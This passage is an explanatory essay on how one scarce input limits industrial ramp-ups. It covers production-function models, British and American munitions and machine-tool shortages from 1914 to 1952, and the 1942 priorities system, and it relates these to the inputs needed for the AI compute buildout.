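# Single-Input Bottlenecks in Past Industrial Expansions and in the AI Compute Buildout

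## How one slow input sets the pace of an expansion

An industry that makes anything complicated needs many inputs at once, such as materials, machines, trained people, buildings and power. When the industry grows slowly, the supplies of these inputs tend to grow together. In a ramp-up, meaning a deliberate and fast expansion of output, they grow at different rates because some inputs take weeks to increase and others take years. At any given moment, one input may therefore limit what the whole industry can make. That input is the bottleneck, or binding input, and it is the only one whose increase would raise output.

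Governments faced this problem when they armed for the two world wars, and so did the builders of nuclear plants and solar panels. It now matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that train and run AI models are trying to multiply their computing power, or compute, within a few years. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, used a forecast of about $600 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft that year. He expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity over the same period. Whether growth can continue at that pace until about 2030 depends partly on whether a single input falls behind the rest.

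### The minimum rule

The simplest model of a bottleneck assumes fixed proportions: each unit of output needs a set amount of every input, and none can replace another. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the supplies of the inputs, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the amounts that one unit of output needs. Output is then

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

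Each ratio is the output that one input could support if the others were plentiful, and actual output equals the smallest ratio. *Resource competition and technological diversity* applies the same formula to a single manufacturing method, on the grounds that a given method doesn't allow one material to be substituted for another.

A munitions works might receive enough steel each week for 1,000 shells and enough fuses for 700, but have machine tools (power-driven machines that cut or shape metal) that can finish only 600. It makes 600 shells a week, and more steel would not increase output. If the owner doubles the number of machine tools, output rises only to 700, because the fuses then run out. The owner has paid for the capacity to make 600 extra shells and has gained 100. Relieving a bottleneck can raise output only to the limit set by the next scarcest input, which is why shortages in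 a ramp-up often seem to move from one input to another.

### Two inputs that grow at different speeds

The munitions works example shows the inputs at a single moment. In a ramp-up their ratios change every month, and over a few years an input's growth rate matters more than its starting level.

Suppose today's output is 1. Buyers want 10% more than that, and demand doubles every year. Input A could support twice today's output, but its supply grows by only 30% a year. Input B can support only today's output, but its supply doubles every year. After t years, output is the smaller of 2 × 1.3ᵗ and 2ᵗ.

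| Year | Demand | Output A could support | Output B could support | Actual output | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | B |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | B |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | A |
| 3 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | A |
| 5 | 35.2 | 7.4 | 32.0 | 7.4 | A |

The two supplies cross when 2ᵗ = 2 × 1.3ᵗ, which gives t = ln 2 / ln(2/1.3), or about 1.6 years. Until then B limits output and A has spare capacity. After that A limits output for as long as the two growth rates hold. Someone who looked at this industry in its first year would correctly name B as the scarce input but would be wrong to expect B to keep limiting growth. A larger reserve of A would not help much. If A could support four times today's output at the start instead of twice, the supplies would cross after about 3.2 years.

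The same thing happens with any number of inputs. In their review of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that when highly complementary inputs grow at different rates, output growth converges to that of the slowest-growing input.

### How far one input can replace another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Manufacturers can often make the same product with less of the scarce input and more of something else, and economists measure how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution:

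σ = − ∂log(Xᵢ/Xⱼ) / ∂log(pᵢ/pⱼ)

Here buyers choose quantities Xᵢ and Xⱼ of two inputs, at prices pᵢ and pⱼ. If the price of copper rises 1% relative to that of aluminium, and buyers cut their use of copper relative to aluminium by 2%, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is zero, buyers use the inputs in the same proportions at any prices, and the minimum rule holds exactly. Trammell and Korinek give the example of bicycle frames and wheels.

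The elasticity σ determines how far output can rise if input A stays at its present level while input B grows without limit. A standard formula for output from two equally weighted inputs is Y = (½Aᵖ + ½Bᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tabulates the resulting ceilings. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double. At about 0.91, the ceiling is 1,024 times the starting level, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. The difference is much smaller if B grows only tenfold, with output rising to 1.8 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5 and about three times at 0.91.

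When the elasticity is below 1, a surplus of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe such inputs as weak links. In the simplest version of their model, if every input but one is unlimited, output equals the quantity of the scarce one.

Substitution also takes time. Producers have to rework their mix of inputs, retool and approve new suppliers, so the elasticity rises with the time they have to adjust, as *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) explains. A whole industry substitutes more readily than any one of its plants, because production shifts towards the plants that cope best. But *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) allows this kind of substitution only in the longest of its four time horizons, and cites evidence that the elasticity can stay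 near zero for considerable periods. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) estimates the elasticity between purchased inputs at 0.0 in eight industries, including paper, food products, and oil and gas extraction. The standard errors range from about 0.09 to 0.34, so small positive values also fit the data.

The minimum rule is therefore a fair approximation for a ramp-up of a year or two, but it is probably too pessimistic over five or ten years. It is hard to say by how much because, as Forethought points out, most estimates come from settings in which the ratio between the inputs varied only about twofold, and a ramp-up can change it by far more.

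### Stocks, flows and waiting times

Steel and fuses become part of the product, so the relevant figure is a flow, the amount that arrives per week or per year. Machines remain after the product is made, so the relevant figure for them is a stock, the number installed and working, and each year's deliveries only add to it. *Resource competition and technological diversity* makes a similar distinction between resources, which production uses up, and "funds", which make the transformation possible and remain afterwards. The EUV lithography tools that print the finest patterns on chips are a stock, since they stay in use for years.

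Inputs that accumulate, such as machines, limit growth differently from inputs that are used up, such as steel. An industry that owns 1,000 machines and receives 200 new ones a year grows by 20% in the first year, 17% in the second and 14% in the third, although deliveries never fall. If the machine builder doubles deliveries to 400 in the first year, capacity grows by 40%. To double capacity in that year, the builder would have to deliver 1,000 machines, as many as the industry already owns. However, if deliveries stop, the installed machines keep working, whereas a factory that loses its steel supply has to close once its inventory runs out.

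AI compute is a stock, and chip production is the flow that adds to it. Installed compute therefore rises even in a year when chip production does not grow. Gigawatts added per year are easy to confuse with gigawatts in operation.

Every expansion has a time to build, the interval between deciding to add capacity and getting output from it. This interval exists even when no input is short, so a wait alone does not prove a shortage. Patel gives a construction time of two to three years for a fab (a chip factory) and less than a year for a data centre, with eight months for Amazon's fastest.

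A buyer observes the lead time, from ordering an item to receiving it in working order, which can include both production time and time spent in a queue. Suppose a supplier needs 18 months to make a machine but quotes four years. The other 30 months are a queue. A second factory would shorten the queue but would do little about the 18 months. In the model in *Network Origins of the Money-Output Relation* (2026), purchased inputs arrive with different lead times, and inputs ordered at different dates replace one another less easily than inputs ordered together. A builder waiting for one late item usually cannot replace it with what is already on the site.

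### Three tests for a binding input

If one input is the bottleneck, the others must by definition be in surplus, so the signs to look for are idle machines or stockpiled materials elsewhere in the industry. In the munitions works, unused steel would pile up in the yard.

A real bottleneck may leave no surplus of the other inputs, because managers who see a shortage coming order less of everything else and the owners of idle plant find other uses for it. A surplus is also hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, estimates how much of the world's supply of certain chip components goes to four large chip designers. The remainder could be unused capacity, other firms' purchases, inventory held by business partners, or an error in the estimates. A remainder of zero would not prove that the four designers used everything, either.

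A more direct way to test for a bottleneck is to see whether adding more of the input raises output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the elasticity of output with respect to an input, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. This differs from the elasticity of substitution. When inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the elasticity of output is one for the binding input and zero for the others.

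This test fails when two inputs are tied. If the machine tools and the fuses could each support exactly 600 shells, more of either one alone would add nothing, and an observer might conclude that neither was scarce. Delays can also mislead an observer. Epoch AI assumes that a finished AI chip ships about ten weeks after its processor wafer is completed and eight weeks after packaging, so extra supply in one quarter may raise shipments only in the next. In a real ramp-up, the other inputs also rarely stay the same, which makes it difficult to attribute a rise in output to any one of them.

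The third place to look for a bottleneck is in queues and prices. Buyers compete hardest for the input that is holding them up, so its waiting times or prices should rise more than those of other inputs. But prices cannot always adjust. In the shortest of the four time horizons in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, prices are fixed and suppliers ration their customers in proportion to earlier deliveries. A carmaker that does not receive the steering wheels it has contracted for cannot simply buy others. Long contracts also limit price changes. According to Patel, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, has more than 98% of its compute on contracts of over three years, and so has little freedom to change its prices.

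Where prices do move, a steep rise may reflect only a small shortage of an input that is very hard to replace. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, a 1% fall in the relative supply of an input raises its relative price by 1/σ per cent, which is 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 10% at an elasticity of 0.1. Queues can also exaggerate a shortage, because nervous buyers place the same order with several suppliers and later cancel the extras.

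Idle plant, queues and prices are visible during a ramp-up, but the effect of relieving a bottleneck usually becomes clear only in hindsight. A historian can therefore identify a bottleneck with more confidence than a forecaster can.

### Delay, cap and stall

Some bottlenecks do far more harm than others. The mildest effect is a delay. In the worked example, input B makes output trail demand by about seven weeks but does not slow its growth. Input A causes a cap, in which output grows only as fast as the scarce input. From 1.6 years onwards, output growth drops from 100% a year to 30%, and the gap between output and demand widens every year. If the supply of A could not grow at all, the result would be a stall, with output doubling in the first year and then staying level.

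A delay and a cap are hard to tell apart at first. In year two of the example, output is 3.4 and demand is 4.4, which fits a delay of four to five months as well as it fits a cap. By year five, output is more than two years behind demand, and the cap is obvious.

The effect of the same input can also change over time. When a stock of machines grows by a constant number each year, it limits the expansion to a falling growth rate, as in the earlier example, where the rate fell from 20% to 14%. If the machine builder then opens new factories and deliveries catch up with demand, people may remember the whole episode as a delay.

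### The parts of a gigawatt of AI compute

A gigawatt of AI compute means the AI chips and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt of power. Patel estimates that it costs roughly $50 billion.

A fab makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. For a gigawatt of Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026, Patel counts about 55,000 processor wafers made with the 3-nanometre process and 6,000 made with the previous generation, the 5-nanometre process. Another 170,000 wafers carry DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. AI processors use DRAM mainly as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on one base. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

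The amount of each input needed per chip varies with manufacturing yield and chip design. To estimate how many wafers are needed, Epoch AI divides the number of chips by the number of dies (individual pieces of silicon) on a wafer, by the share of dies that work, and by the share of those that survive packaging. If a wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work and 95% of those survive packaging, it yields about 40 usable dies. Raising the share that work to 80% would yield 14% more from the same number of wafers. New designs can increase the amount needed. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 carries 288, so a given supply of memory is enough for fewer than a third as many of the newer chip. Packaging faults also increase demand for all the earlier inputs, because the processor and memory in a failed package are lost.

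The finished chips go into servers, which need networking equipment, cooling and a building to house them. The building needs electrical equipment, including large power transformers, which are custom-built units that change voltage between the high-voltage grid and a power plant, substation or very large customer. To draw power from the grid, the site must also complete grid interconnection, which covers the studies, agreements and works that come before any large connection. Each gigawatt of capacity needs wafers, memory and packaging once, and the building and its transformers last for years, but the site needs electricity every hour. Running one gigawatt for a full year uses almost 8.8 terawatt-hours.

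Each of these parts has inputs of its own. Wafers come from a fab, the fab depends on its machines, and the makers of those machines depend on their own suppliers. The minimum rule applies at every level, so the limiting input may be several companies up the supply chain from the company that wants the compute.

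## Skilled workers and machine tools in two world wars, 1914–1942

In the spring of 1915 the British army in France ran short of shells. Factories could not finish rounds because they lacked fuses and other parts, and they lacked those parts because skilled metalworkers and machine tools were scarce. The firms that built machine tools had themselves lost skilled men to the army. The United States faced a similar shortage from 1939. In 1940 TIME magazine wrote that machine tools were the first industry people called a bottleneck when Washington began to talk of national defence.

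### Shell bodies without fuses

The shell shortage came sooner than the armies of 1914 had expected. Strachan (2016), in *Shells Crisis of 1915*, dates it to the first six weeks of war for France and to November 1914 for Britain and Germany. According to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Munitions of War*, the British army entered the war with a reserve of less than a million rounds of artillery ammunition and had received 217 million by the end of 1918. The War Office, which ran the army, at first ordered only from government factories and a few armament firms. It left those firms to find their own subcontractors, and they took on far more work than they could deliver.

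The political crisis that followed made David Lloyd George minister of munitions. In December 1915 he told Parliament that in May 1915 Germany had been making about 250,000 shells a day, most of them high-explosive, while Britain had been making 2,500 high-explosive shells and 13,000 shrapnel shells a day. Shrapnel shells scatter bullets and do little harm to trenches. Contractors were delivering only 16% of the high-explosive shell bodies (the steel cases) they had promised, and deliveries of the other components were even further behind.

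A shell body is useless without a fuse, a primer, a cartridge case, propellant and explosive, and workers must then fill and assemble the round. None of these parts can replace another, so the minimum rule held almost exactly, with the scarcest part limiting the number of finished rounds. Lloyd George complained that as soon as his staff had caught up on primers, another component ran short.

Fuses caused the most trouble in the early period, according to *British Workshops and the War* (Addison, 1917), a speech by a later minister of munitions. A fuse that is too sensitive can burst the shell inside the gun, and one that is too safe leaves it unexploded. Each round for the 18-pounder field gun required 183 checks with gauges (Addison, 1917). Shell bodies were much easier, and almost any engineering shop could make them.

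Britain's stockpiles also suggest that shell bodies were not the binding input. Once the new ministry had spread its orders among ordinary engineering firms, light shell bodies arrived faster than fuses did and faster than the filling factories could handle them. By the summer of 1916 Britain had an enormous stock of light shell, and the ministry let some of its American orders lapse. However, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the ministry had built up part of this stock on purpose.

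Some of the delay had causes other than scarce labour. Britain was short of pure TNT, so it used a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate, but for months technicians could not design a fuse that detonated the mixture reliably. Repeated design changes held back the filling factories until mid-May 1916.

Poor distribution made matters worse. The National Archives' *Delivering goods* explains that the available parts were spread unevenly, so one contractor might wait for detonators while another waited for cases. Glynn West, the official in charge of ammunition, sent the available parts to the contractors closest to finishing their orders, which produced more complete rounds without increasing the supply of components.

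### Dilution

Parts were missing because too few people could make them. Until March 1915, Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, held that any man who wished to should be free to enlist, and recruiting officers took skilled mechanics along with everyone else. *A War of Machinery*, by Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, cites a trade magazine's March 1915 survey of 114 machine-tool firms. About three-quarters of them had lost between 10% and 29% of their workers in the first six months of war, and the average loss was 17%. The Navy employed most of the engineers who remained in munitions work. Firms poached men from one another, which raised wages without increasing the number of skilled workers.

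The government responded with dilution, which Historic England's *Shell manufacture* defines as breaking skilled work into repetitive tasks that unskilled or semi-skilled workers could perform. On an ordinary lathe, a skilled worker reads the drawing, chooses and sets each cutting tool, and measures the result. A turret lathe carries several cutting tools on a rotating head. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) describes how a skilled worker sets up the turret lathe once, and an unskilled operator then moves levers to bring each tool into position in a fixed order. The operator checks the piece against a gauge instead of measuring it. A high-explosive shell took 29 machining operations, with 39 gauges in the workshop and another 21 for the inspectors.

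The unions had good reason to resist, because if newcomers could do a craftsman's job, employers might keep them on after the war at lower pay. On 15 March 1915 the engineering workers agreed to limited substitution on the main conditions that semi-skilled workers and women would receive the district rate of the men they replaced, and that the old rules would return when the war ended. Later that month union leaders signed the broader Treasury Agreement. They promised to recommend that their members suspend restrictive practices, and in return the government would see that private employers did not keep the extra profit. According to the Trades Union Congress's own history, the unions also promised not to strike during the war and to send unsettled disputes to arbitration.

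Little changed in the workshops for some months, partly because the government and the armament firms had not yet settled the limits on profits. The Munitions of War Act of July 1915 gave the bargain legal force. It banned strikes and lockouts, made arbitration compulsory and taxed away part of the profits of firms under government control. Workers who wanted to move to one of these firms needed a leaving certificate from their previous employer, a rule meant to stop poaching. The government also set a minimum wage of £1 a week for unskilled women.

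Addison reported that staff at Woolwich, the main government arsenal, rose from 10,866 in August 1914 to 73,571 by June 1917, and the number of women from 125 to nearly 25,000. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis record that ammunition deliveries rose from 2.3 million rounds in the third quarter of 1915 to 8.8 million in the second quarter of 1916, then stayed close to 9 million a quarter for the rest of the year. The steady figures understate the growth in output because factories were moving from light shells to heavy ones.

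It is hard to say how much of the increase came from dilution, because imports, new factories, better distribution and government control of machinery all arrived at about the same time. The ministry's own orders produced no complete round until April 1916, so the shells of the previous autumn and winter came from War Office orders.

The drive for quantity also lowered quality. Manufacturers pressed for looser specifications and quicker inspection, and many used second-hand or unsuitable machines. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis report that 30% of the shells fired on the Somme in 1916 were duds. Addison, who was defending his own ministry, told Parliament that the proportion was not high. He also said that premature bursts had been at least ten times as common a year earlier. Usable output therefore rose more slowly than deliveries did in 1916.

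### The demand for machines and for people to set them

Dilution reduced the skill needed to make each shell, but it required skilled workers to build the special machines, make the gauges, set up the tools and repair what inexperienced operators broke. The expansion now needed far more machine tools, and the trade that made them was among the hardest to dilute. Employers argued that new workers were unsuited to the accurate, specialised machining of tool components.

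In October 1915 the British machine-tool trade employed only 500 women among 35,000 workers. In January 1916 Lloyd George summoned forty of its leaders and accused them of leaving 90% of their machinery idle at night. The employers replied that the army had not returned their skilled men, so they had too few supervisors for a night shift. If they were right, the idle machines indicate that skilled labour was the binding input. The number of women rose from about 1,100 in January to 3,100 in July, but the night shift hardly grew, and total employment in the trade fell over the year.

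The shortage was also partly the owners' choice. Many of them expected a short war and did not want to be left with plant that nobody needed. In November 1914 the chairman of Greenwood & Batley, an engineering firm in Leeds, refused to invest more in making shell lathes because he predicted a glut after the war. Alfred Herbert, the largest British toolmaker, put off expanding its toolroom until January 1915 because it worried about tying up too much capital in government contracts. Some large firms also opposed employing women and held back others that were willing to do so.

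From July 1915 the government controlled the whole machine-tool trade. It took a census of machinery, stopped toolmakers from building machines that the war did not require, restricted exports and moved unused machines to firms that could work them. Lloyd George claimed an almost immediate effect. By December, he reported, deliveries of high-explosive shell bodies had risen from 16% of the number promised to more than 80%, and the number promised had also grown. He was reporting on his own department, however. It had also sent experts into the factories and organised the supply of metal, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the control of machine tools.

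The National Projectile Factories, which the ministry built to make heavy shells, show how quickly the limit on output could move from machines to people. They had ordered 9,091 machines for delivery by May 1916 and had received 6,888, about three-quarters. Yet in July only 41% of the delivered machines were running, and the factories were making 20% of the shells they were designed to make. Addison blamed poor management, above all a failure to train enough tool setters, who prepare machines for their operators. Under the same training scheme, one firm trained 84 workers and another only 13.

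### American toolmakers from 1939

American toolmakers entered the next war with many of the same habits. According to TIME, about 800 small family-owned firms shared a normal market of $100–150 million a year and used little or no mass production. TIME's *Bottlenecks*, from the autumn of 1939, called toolmaking "artisan-like" and said some specialised machines took up to two years to make. The firms had little capital to expand and depended on craftsmen, whom they could not train quickly.

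Their customers had also bought very little during the Depression. In a survey by the toolmaker Warner & Swasey, 67% of almost 121,000 machines in use dated from before 1928. Ristuccia and Tooze found that American metalworking had about 10% fewer tools in 1940 than in 1930. When war orders came, aircraft makers, carmakers, arsenals and foreign governments all wanted machines at once.

TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reported that most toolmakers tried to avoid a large expansion and preferred to ration their customers. They knew that their orders collapse when their customers stop growing. By the end of 1940 they had added 30% to their floor space, but their backlog was growing faster and equalled about a year of work at full capacity. A new buyer could therefore expect to wait about a year, even for a machine that took a few months to build.

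The machine tool industry still grew quickly. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, from early 1942, reported that the industry's workforce had risen from 43,000 to 110,000 in two years, and its annual deliveries from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941. A few months later, TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* printed lower figures for 1941 from the National Machine Tool Builders' Association.

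| Year | Builders' association | Other contemporary or official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | $200 million |
| 1940 | $450 million | more than $400 million |
| 1941 | $775 million | $840 million |
| 1942 | $1,500 million (forecast) | $1,540 million |

The two figures for 1941 differ by about 8%, more likely because they cover different firms or kinds of machine than because one measures production and the other deliveries. One count may have included presses, for example, which shape metal without cutting it. An industry with a long queue of buyers could hardly have delivered 8% more than it made. On either figure, output in 1941 was about four times that of 1939.

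The official figure for 1942, $1,540 million, comes from the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, in *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). That is about $128 million a month, which seems to conflict with the average of $100 million a month that Ristuccia and Tooze give for April 1942 to June 1943. But the Senate figure probably includes presses and other forming machines, and the committee put the normal output of cutting machines at about four times that of forming machines. At that ratio, cutting machines would account for about $103 million a month, so the two sources may well agree.

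Tool output thus doubled roughly every year from 1939 to 1942. That is fast growth for a craft industry, but the War Production Board, which directed the American war economy, asked for $166 million of tools a month for 1942, or about $2 billion over the year, and the industry delivered roughly three-quarters of that. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the effect looks more like a delay than a cap.

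The delay could be long because plants needed machine tools before they could make weapons. TIME reported in 1942 that most weapons then in use were about six months old. They came from plants that had opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered late in 1940. A tool built in 1942 would contribute to weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944.

Officials were slow to plan for the need for machine tools. American Machinist's *1940s*, a trade history, reports that Mason Britton, who organised the distribution of tools for the government, found officials convinced that the country needed new plants but mostly unaware that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools. The aircraft industry is the best-known case of factories waiting for machines. At the end of 1940 it was delivering about $55 million of aircraft a month against a backlog of $3.5 billion, which would have taken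 more than five years to clear at that rate. Planemakers blamed the toolmakers, but TIME called this their "best alibi". Many smaller planemakers were reluctant to expand, and Republic Aviation laid off 50 men because it could not get parts.

### Five ways to get more from the toolmakers

**Priorities** decided who received a tool first. Britton worked out the American system, and in December 1940 the government placed a long list of tools under export control, when Britain was taking about a fifth of the industry's output. Priorities do not create machines, and they help only if the favoured plant can use what it receives. In the First World War, Britain gave the National Projectile Factories a high priority, but more than half of their machines stood idle because there were too few setters. The shell factory at Bradford, which had a lower priority, had to work mainly with second-hand lathes,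 whose faults and repairs reduced accuracy and output.

**Orders placed ahead of demand** eased the owners' fear of a glut. In the United States the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that financed war factories, placed "pool orders" for standard tools before it knew who would use them, so the government carried the risk that no buyer would appear. The effect of these orders is hard to isolate because private orders were rising too. The result was clearer in Britain. In August 1915 Lloyd George ordered enough heavy guns for 100 divisions, although the War Office was planning for 70, and let the armament firms buy tools and expand their factories. When the army raised its demands a year later, during the Battle of the Somme, his surplus orders covered the increase for every type of heavy howitzer except the 6-inch.

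Running machines for longer hours was the quickest remedy because it required no new equipment. Monarch Machine Tool was the first American company to run two shifts for the war effort. Britain had already run into the limits of this approach in 1915, when ninety-hour weeks were common in the Glasgow area and labour relations deteriorated. An extra shift also requires more workers, and the United States had more available. Gropman (1996) reports in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. This helps to explain why the American toolmaking workforce more than doubled in two years, while the British one shrank from about 42,000 to 37,000 between January 1916 and March 1917.

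Subcontracting let toolmakers use other firms' machines and workers. William Knudsen, a leading defence official, scolded the industry in 1940 for doing too little of it. Owners may have feared the extra management. When Greenwood & Batley spread its work among fifty small firms in 1914–15, it ran into further administrative problems. Contemporary reports give no good figures for how much American output came from subcontractors in 1940–42.

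**Conversion** of existing plant helped because some firms began to build machine tools, as Lancashire's textile-machinery makers had done in 1915, and others used their own idle tools to make weapons. By the autumn of 1939 Borg Warner, a supplier of car parts, was making 90% of the hydraulic and fuel pumps in American aircraft. The New York printing-press maker R. Hoe was making engine parts and gun mechanisms. The carmakers stopped building passenger cars in February 1942 and retooled for war production. Conversion could save months of waiting, but a factory needed good toolmakers to adapt its old machines, and their skills were already scarce.

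American machine tool output peaked in 1942, and shipments stayed high until about mid-1943. New orders must have fallen earlier, since the builders still had a backlog to work through. Once the war plants had their machines, they needed new ones mainly for replacement or design changes, even though weapons production was still rising. The builders' fear of a glut proved correct. American Machinist estimates that they made about 800,000 tools during the war and that 300,000 surplus machines then came onto the market.

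### Did the number of tools matter, or the type?

The American shortage could have been of machine tools in general or only of particular kinds. Ristuccia and Tooze provide a way to test this by comparing the tools installed in Germany and the United States, using German official censuses and large American sample surveys.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tools installed, 1930 | 702,000 | 1,048,000 |
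| Tools installed, January 1945 | 1,565,000 | 1,518,000 |
| Metalworking output in 1944 (1929 = 100) | 325 | 382 |
| Tools per employee, January 1945 (US = 100) | 147 | 100 |

Germany more than doubled its stock of machine tools while the American stock grew by 45%, yet American output rose by more. By the end of the war Germany had almost 50% more tools per worker than the United States, but American workers were still much more productive. If the total number of tools had limited output, Germany should have pulled ahead.

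Germany and the United States bought very different kinds of machine tools. Germany kept adding general-purpose lathes and ended with almost three times as many engine lathes per worker as the United States. American firms concentrated on a narrower range of tools. Between 1940 and 1945 their stock of thread grinders grew almost eightfold, their stock of precision boring machines more than sixfold, and their stock of centreless grinders, which finish round engine parts at high speed, almost fivefold. Ristuccia and Tooze call these and similar machines "bottleneck tools", and count about a third of a million of them by the end of the war. An aircraft engine factory cannot replace a missing gear cutter with three spare lathes, so a modest increase in the total number of tools could support a large rise in output if the added tools were the right ones.

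The evidence for this is good but incomplete. A fast-growing stock of one type of machine shows that buyers badly wanted it, but does not prove that a shortage of it limited output. High American prices are also weak evidence of a shortage. In 1942, American gear-cutting machines cost 3.8 times as much as German ones, but the ratio for planers was 4.1, and the American stock of planers barely grew during the war. The American prices may also have included motors and attachments that the German prices left out.

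German industry was also buying mass-production machines, and it improved its position relative to the United States in every such category between 1930 and 1945, so the type of tool cannot explain the whole difference between the two countries either. However, Germany remained far behind in multiple-spindle automatic lathes, which machine several pieces at once. It doubled its stock but still had only 30% as many per worker as the United States, and Ristuccia and Tooze suspect that supply was the limit.

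They attribute almost two-thirds of American output growth from 1929 to 1944 to higher productivity, and only 3–6% to additional machine tools. The productivity gains came partly from long production runs in factories safe from bombing, while Germany relied heavily on forced labour. But their method counts machines, not the hours they ran, so a second shift on an existing lathe appears as higher productivity. The small contribution of new tools is therefore consistent with a harmful shortage, in which firms had enough of most tools if they used them harder, but a minority of types held up production.

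### The Korean War shortage

American manufacturers ran short of machine tools again after the Korean War began in June 1950. The Senate committee heard from an Alabama machine shop that would have to wait at least 15 months for a surface grinder. A Texas firm had ordered a turret lathe in September 1950 for delivery in May 1951. The builder postponed delivery five times and by early 1952 was promising the lathe for that June. An Illinois shop had 38 machines idle because it lacked one type, automatic screw machines, and its workforce had fallen from 50 to 5.

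The priority system also put small firms at a disadvantage, because they could not bid for many defence contracts without the right machines and could not get priority for a machine without a defence contract.

Meanwhile, tools from the previous war lay unused in schools, which had bought them cheaply as surplus. One witness had found a lathe still in its crate in a shed behind a Florida high school. The government had kept such poor records of the sales that it often could not tell who owned the machines. But these tools would not have ended the shortage. By May 1952 a recovery programme had located 2,681 machines and allocated 397 to contractors or the armed forces. The committee valued the recovered tools at about $1.8 million, roughly 2% of what the industry shipped in January 1952. Jet engines and other new weapons also needed machines that had not existed in 1945.

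The more serious lapse was in how the toolmakers were treated. The committee had expected them to repeat their wartime growth, but they had just come through a severe slump and needed early help with materials and prices. Instead, in January 1951 the government froze prices at the level charged for goods shipped in the previous few weeks. Because a tool took 6 to 12 months to build, many of those prices had been set before the Korean War and did not cover the higher cost of labour and materials, so builders were reluctant to expand. A government directive in July 1951 began a coordinated programme, which brought higher price ceilings in August and later a special priority for materials.

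Monthly shipments rose from about $25 million in July 1950 to $48 million in July 1951 and $86 million in January 1952. Swan Bergstrom, the official who carried out much of the programme, called the directive the turning point. It probably helped builders finish machines sooner, but shipments had already almost doubled in the year before it. Tools took 6 to 12 months to build, so many of those shipped in January 1952 must have been under construction before the directive took effect.

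## Steel, copper and the dispute over what was feasible, 1942–1943

By 1942 many of the new American war plants had their machine tools and were competing for steel, copper, aluminium and parts. The armed services and other government buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first six months of that year, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war effort. That was more than the whole American economy had produced in its best previous year. Industry could not complete all the contracts on time, and the government had no good way of choosing between them.

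### When nearly every order had the top priority

The government gave contracts priority ratings, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes priorities inflation, in which more and more orders received the highest rating. The ratings originally ran from A-1 to A-10, followed by ten grades each of B and C. Officials had little reason to give a contract less than A-1, since a lower rating might make them responsible for a late delivery. Contractors could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they too chose A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added AA and AAA above them.

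Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a month and has orders for 180 tons. If 60 of those tons are rated A-1, the mill makes them first. If all 180 tons are rated A-1, the mill can't use the rating to decide which 80 tons to leave out. A top rating came to be called a "hunting license" because it let a buyer seek materials but didn't guarantee them.

In May 1942 the Army-Navy Munitions Board, which issued the military's ratings, proposed a new set of AA classes. The recommendations printed in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) include the objection that these classes would cover practically the entire military programme. All of the army's planned ammunition would have been rated AA-1, however late in the war the army needed it. The scheme left out essential civilian needs and, apparently, half of the ocean-going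 merchant ships due that year.

Ratings also did not show when an order was needed. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders filled them in the order they arrived. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, explains that the navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year away from launching while the army waited for something it needed urgently. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, at a time when the navy badly needed escort vessels.

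In the second half of 1942, the War Production Board tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each metal-using manufacturer reported its orders, stocks and needs, and the board decided how much of each material that plant could buy. The reports revealed large excess inventories. But the board had to decide allocations for some 30,000 plants, and many parts makers did not know which weapons their products would go into.

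### What Kuznets, Nathan and May calculated

Better rationing could not have made the military programme possible if its total was too large. Three economists at the War Production Board set out to measure the excess. Robert Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee, Simon Kuznets ran the committee's research section, and Stacy May headed the Statistics Division.

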